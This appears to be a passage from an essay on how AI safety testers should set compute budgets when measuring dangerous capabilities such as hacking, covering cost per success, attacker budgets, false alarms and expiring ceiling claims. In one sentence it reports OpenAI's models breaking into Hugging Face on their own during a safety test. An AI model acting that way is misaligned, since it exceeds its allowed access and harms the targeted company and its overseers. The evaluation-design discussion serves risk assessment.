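A conventional sum keeps tests cheap and makes this year's scores comparable with last year's. The $125 in this example is slightly more than a typical safety test costs by Brown's estimate. But that sum is unrelated to the group's $64,000, and a test capped at $125 understates the group's chance of success by 45 percentage points.

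Spending until the curve is flat gives the right verdict here only by luck, because the rule ignores the group's budget. If the group had $8,000, its chance of success would be 32% and the developer wouldn't need the safeguards, but the tester would still report 62%. The rule is also impractical, because to see that the curve is flat at $512,000, the tester has to double the cap to $1,024,000, and one run of that size would take 14 months. AISI is working on a more modest version, called "minimum informative budgets", which checks whether extra compute still increases the number of tasks a model can solve.

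The point where a curve flattens also varies between models. On the hacking challenges that Kassianik and colleagues used, most models gained little after about 50 tool calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still finding new solutions after 800. A tester who based the limit on the other models would have underestimated DeepSeek.

### Where a success costs least

The cost-per-success rule comes from Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, which defines the measure as

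expected cost per success = total cost of all runs / number of successful runs

On one of Irregular's hacking challenges, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs. Each run cost $3.81, so a success cost about $224. On a harder challenge, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Many criminals could afford either sum, so a low success rate does not by itself show that a model is harmless.

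The result depends on the cap. The successful runs on the harder challenge cost only $7.15 on average, so most of the money went into runs that failed. If every success came within the first $10, a $10 cap would have brought the cost per success down to about $240. AISI therefore suggests calculating the measure at several caps. It expects a U-shaped curve, because very low caps produce few successes and very high ones mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The invented model has such a curve, assuming that each run uses its whole budget:

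| Cap per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $125 | 2% | $6,250 |
| $250 | 7% | $3,571 |
| $500 | 12% | $4,167 |
| $64,000 | 47% | about $136,000 |

AISI proposes the bottom of the U as a way to estimate capability without overspending. On a straight-line curve, however, the bottom comes too early for that. If each doubling adds *b* points, the cost per success is lowest when

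success rate = *b* / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × *b*

At 5 points per doubling, that is about 7%. For the model in AISI's illustration, which might reach 30% at 50 million tokens, the rule would stop the test at about 3 million tokens, when the model succeeds 8% of the time. The bottom comes later on very hard tasks, where a model has no successes until it has used many tokens.

The measure works much better for an attacker who doesn't care which company it gets into. With $64,000, such an attacker could make 256 runs of $250, each against a different company, and expect about 18 break-ins. If it spent everything on one company, it would have a 47% chance of a single break-in. Irregular recommends the measure for attackers who have many targets and can tolerate failed attempts, but warns against relying on it when a failed attempt would alert an important target.

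When a model never succeeds, the formula divides by zero, but the total spent still gives a lower bound on the cost per success. After *n* failures in a row, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level, so the cost per success at that cap is at least about a third of the total. A hundred failures at $100 each imply a cost per success of at least roughly $3,300, which a group with $64,000 could afford.

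### The argument for the actor's budget

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown proposed updating safety frameworks to account for "realistic high-compute use". Brown said developers designed many of their frameworks when a model could do little more with $10 million than with $10, so they didn't need to specify a budget. Now a model can do more with each increase, and its performance often levels off only at budgets too large to test. Brown recommends that testers set a budget or plot performance across the full range of budgets, and that they project results beyond what they can afford to test.

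The case for using the actor's budget has three premises:

1. The model's score is still rising when the test stops.
2. The release decision depends on what real attackers and deployers will achieve with the model.
3. Those actors will spend only so much, and testers can estimate how much.

If all three premises are true, a claim about a model's maximum capability has to hold at the largest amount the actor would spend. Brown does not lay out the argument in these steps, and the third premise comes more from other writers. Irregular wants testers to base their limits on the resources of relevant attackers. Cerruti, in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, argues that attackers will spend more when they expect a larger payoff. At least one developer's framework already calls for testers to extrapolate to the resources of the actors in its threat models. *Evaluating AI Providers'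 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that provision a score of 75% and recommended more detail on those resources.

The best evidence against the first premise comes from Ruiloba Portilla, who found that scores levelled off at some number of tokens in every release period studied. But each curve in that study plots the average score of the ten best models at each budget, so it doesn't show how any one model improves, and several of the benchmarks consist of exam questions. The number of tokens at which scores peaked also grew over time on most of the benchmarks. The premise seems true for hacking and false for some other tasks. For example, Kassianik and colleagues found that a larger budget did not meaningfully improve performance in defensive security work. Where the premise is false, the rule does no harm, because the score at the actor's budget equals the score at the plateau.

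The second premise is hard to dispute for a release decision, although a developer may have other reasons to test. In lecture slides, Brown calls large budgets "a window into the future", because something that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. That is a good reason to run a few tests with budgets larger than any current attacker would spend, but not to treat the model as if attackers could already spend that much.

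The third premise is the weakest. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects figures on what attackers have spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost $50,000 or less. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. A tester whose reference actor is "a terrorist group" could therefore justify budgets that differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Past spending may also underestimate future spending, since these groups couldn't buy expert help from a model. The premise is much safer when the reference actor is the developer, which knows its own budget.

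### When the budget is wrong by a factor of ten

A mistake about the actor's budget affects the score in the same way as a mistake about the token price. If the score rises by a constant amount with each doubling of the budget, a tenfold error shifts it by about 3.3 times that amount, whether the true budget is $10,000 instead of $1,000 or $10 million instead of $1 million. That is about 5 points at o3-preview's average gain of 1.6 points per doubling, about 1 point on SWE-Bench Pro, and about 18 points in AISI's illustration. Uncertainty about attackers' budgets is therefore a much more serious objection on some tests than on others.

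For the invented model, the error would change the verdict. If the criminal group really had $6,400, its chance of success would be about 30% instead of 47%, and so would fall below the 40% threshold. The tester can make the disagreement easier to resolve by reporting the budget at which the model reaches the threshold. The success rate is 37% at $16,000 and 42% at $32,000, so it reaches 40% at about $24,000. People who disagree about whether the group has $50,000 or $500,000 then don't need to settle the question, because either sum is enough to reach the threshold.

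Knowing this break-even budget also tempts a developer to underestimate the attacker's resources. If the figure is $24,000, the developer might decide that the group probably has $20,000. Zhang recommends specifying the attacker before the test, much as medical researchers register how they will analyse a trial before they see the data.

### False alarms and delays

If the reference actor is rich enough, the tester may flag almost every capable model. Anthropic has already come close to this problem. Zhang reports that in February 2026 the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic warned that a clear answer might soon be difficult or impossible to get.

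Large tests also take time, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers are getting far less time with models before release, while computing costs rise. Testing can also be dangerous. Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own during a safety test in July.

How much a false alarm matters depends on how the developer responds. When OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it began monitoring all of the model's agentic use for risky actions and planned tests with government agencies. These measures cost money and may inconvenience users, but they are much milder than keeping the model off the market.

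The two possible mistakes can be weighed directly. If unnecessary safeguards cost *D* and leaving out necessary ones costs *L*, the developer should add them when the chance that they are necessary exceeds

*D* / (*D* + *L*)

With *D* at $20 million and *L* at $480 million, the formula gives 4%. A developer facing such costs should accept many false alarms. If the only available response were to cancel a model worth $2 billion, the formula would give about 81%, and a cap based on the richest conceivable attacker would be hard to justify.

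I think the objection succeeds in one common case, where an older model that anyone can use already reaches the threshold at the same budget. Delaying the new model then prevents little harm, so the tester should run both models at the attacker's budget and report the difference.

Testers can also save some of the time and money. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes research in which testers used 100 to 200 times less compute on HELM, a broad set of language-model tests, and got nearly the same ranking. A related method, Flash-HELM, tests every model with little compute, then uses more only on the highest scorers. A safety tester could do something similar, but would have to watch for models that score poorly on a small budget but improve quickly with a larger one, since the first round could miss them.

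### Search or capability

Another objection is that one success in a thousand attempts shows the power of search rather than the model's own ability. For example, a program can open a lock without any skill by trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs.

For a release decision, though, the result matters more than what to call it. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, at a total cost of under $20,000. One run found a 27-year-old flaw, and the others produced several dozen more findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so $20,000 is a fairer estimate of what it cost to find the flaw. An attacker who found the flaw first could have used it however many runs had failed.

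The PIN example does show that a tester should compare the model with ordinary software run on the same budget. If the software could find the same flaw, the model adds no danger. People had searched OpenBSD with other methods for decades without finding this flaw, which suggests that the model added a great deal.

The objection also holds for comparisons between models. In the No Priors interview, Brown pointed out that anyone can beat a model's published score by running it five times and having a judge choose the best answer. The improvement may disappear when a single run gets the same total compute. An evaluator comparing two models' capabilities should therefore give both the same budget.

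Sampling many answers is much less useful when nobody can reliably pick out the correct one. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, a small model gave the right answer 24.2% of the time in a single attempt. With 16 attempts, it gave the right answer at least once on 68.9% of the problems, but a selection method that used a trained checker chose the right answer on only 38.0%. Even the correct answers often came with bad reasoning. A second AI model judged the reasoning sound in just 12 of the 195 cases it examined.

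More attempts may not close this gap. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) shows that a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers puts a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose each attempt has a chance *p* of being correct and accepted, and a chance *q* of being wrong but accepted. The first accepted answer is then correct with probability

*p* / (*p* + *q*)

If each attempt has a 1% chance (*p*) of producing a correct answer and a 2% chance (*q*) of producing a wrong one that the user accepts, the user's chance of ending up with a correct answer is at most one in three, however many attempts they make. This limit matters little to a hacker, who can test each accepted answer and continue after a false one, but it is a real obstacle in laboratory work. A tester should therefore count mass sampling in full only when the reference actor could check the answers.

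### Why low-budget results matter too

Even a perfect result at the criminal group's budget would leave out people with much less money, who are far more numerous. McFadyen and colleagues recommend studying both ends of the curve, because the low end shows how accessible a capability is. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the harm from a type of cyberattack using factors that amount to

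yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 10,000 amateurs each spend $250 on one attempt a year. At the invented model's 7% success rate, they would break into about 700 companies. If each break-in caused $20,000 of damage, the yearly harm would be $14 million. Suppose also that ten criminal groups each spend $64,000 a year on attacking one company. They would succeed 4.7 times on average and, at $5 million of damage each time, cause $23.5 million of harm. A tester who considered only the criminal groups would miss more than a third of the total.

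A test's budget affects only one factor in this formula, the chance of success, which is also one of the easier factors to estimate. In the study, nine security experts estimated how AI would change the risk of ransomware, and they disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage than about the chances of success.

Once a tester has run the long test, results for smaller budgets cost almost nothing. Kassianik and colleagues took completed runs and recalculated the scores as if each had stopped at $0.80. A tester with logs of $64,000 runs could do the same for $250, $8,000 or any other smaller sum. The recalculated scores may be slightly too low, because a model told it has only $250 might work faster.

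### A ceiling claim with an expiry date

Suppose the developer also tests a smaller model on the same network, and it succeeds in 16 of 200 runs with a cap of $2,000. A usable ceiling claim might read:

> As of 1 December 2026, a criminal group with ten professionals and $64,000 for inference would have about an 18% chance of using this model to break into a company like the one simulated in testing, or 33% on cautious assumptions. Both are below the 40% threshold. The group can buy 64 billion tokens, including re-read text, at $1 per million, and gets one run per company. In testing, a version of the model that does not refuse requests succeeded in 8% of 200 runs (95% range: 5% to 13%), each capped at $2,000, or 2 billion tokens. The main estimate starts at 8% and adds 2 percentage points for each of the five doublings from $2,000 to $64,000. The cautious estimate starts at 13%, the top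 of the range, and adds 4 points per doubling. The claim expires on 1 June 2027.

With this much detail, a reader can challenge any of the assumptions. The most important may be that the group gets only one run per company. If it could make 32 independent runs at $2,000 each against the same company, its chance of success would be 93%, and the claim would be badly wrong.

The expiry date depends on prices. The claim's margin is the number of times more inference the group would need to reach the threshold, and the claim lasts for

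years = log(margin) / log(yearly fall in price)

On the cautious estimate, the model is 7 points short of the threshold, or 1.75 doublings, so the margin is about 3.4. If prices fall tenfold a year, the claim lasts just over six months. On the main estimate, the model is 11 doublings short, so the margin is about 2,000 and the claim lasts more than three years at the same rate of price decline. A claim meant to last two years needs a margin of 10², or 100, which only the main estimate provides. If prices fell as fast as in Brown's example, from $1 million to $100 in a year, the cautious margin would last about seven weeks.

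Treating a claim about one model as valid for only six months is cautious, because most of the recent fall in prices came from new models. The tenfold rate better suits a claim that criminals can't carry out this attack for $64,000 with any model.

For a model with downloadable weights, cheaper chips alone would use up the cautious margin in about three and a half years, at the 30% a year that Gundlach and colleagues assume. Better software and prompts would use it up sooner. When a claim about a hosted model expires, the developer can test again, add safeguards or withdraw the model. As Zhang points out, nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so the margin has to be large enough at release to last as long as people are likely to use the model.
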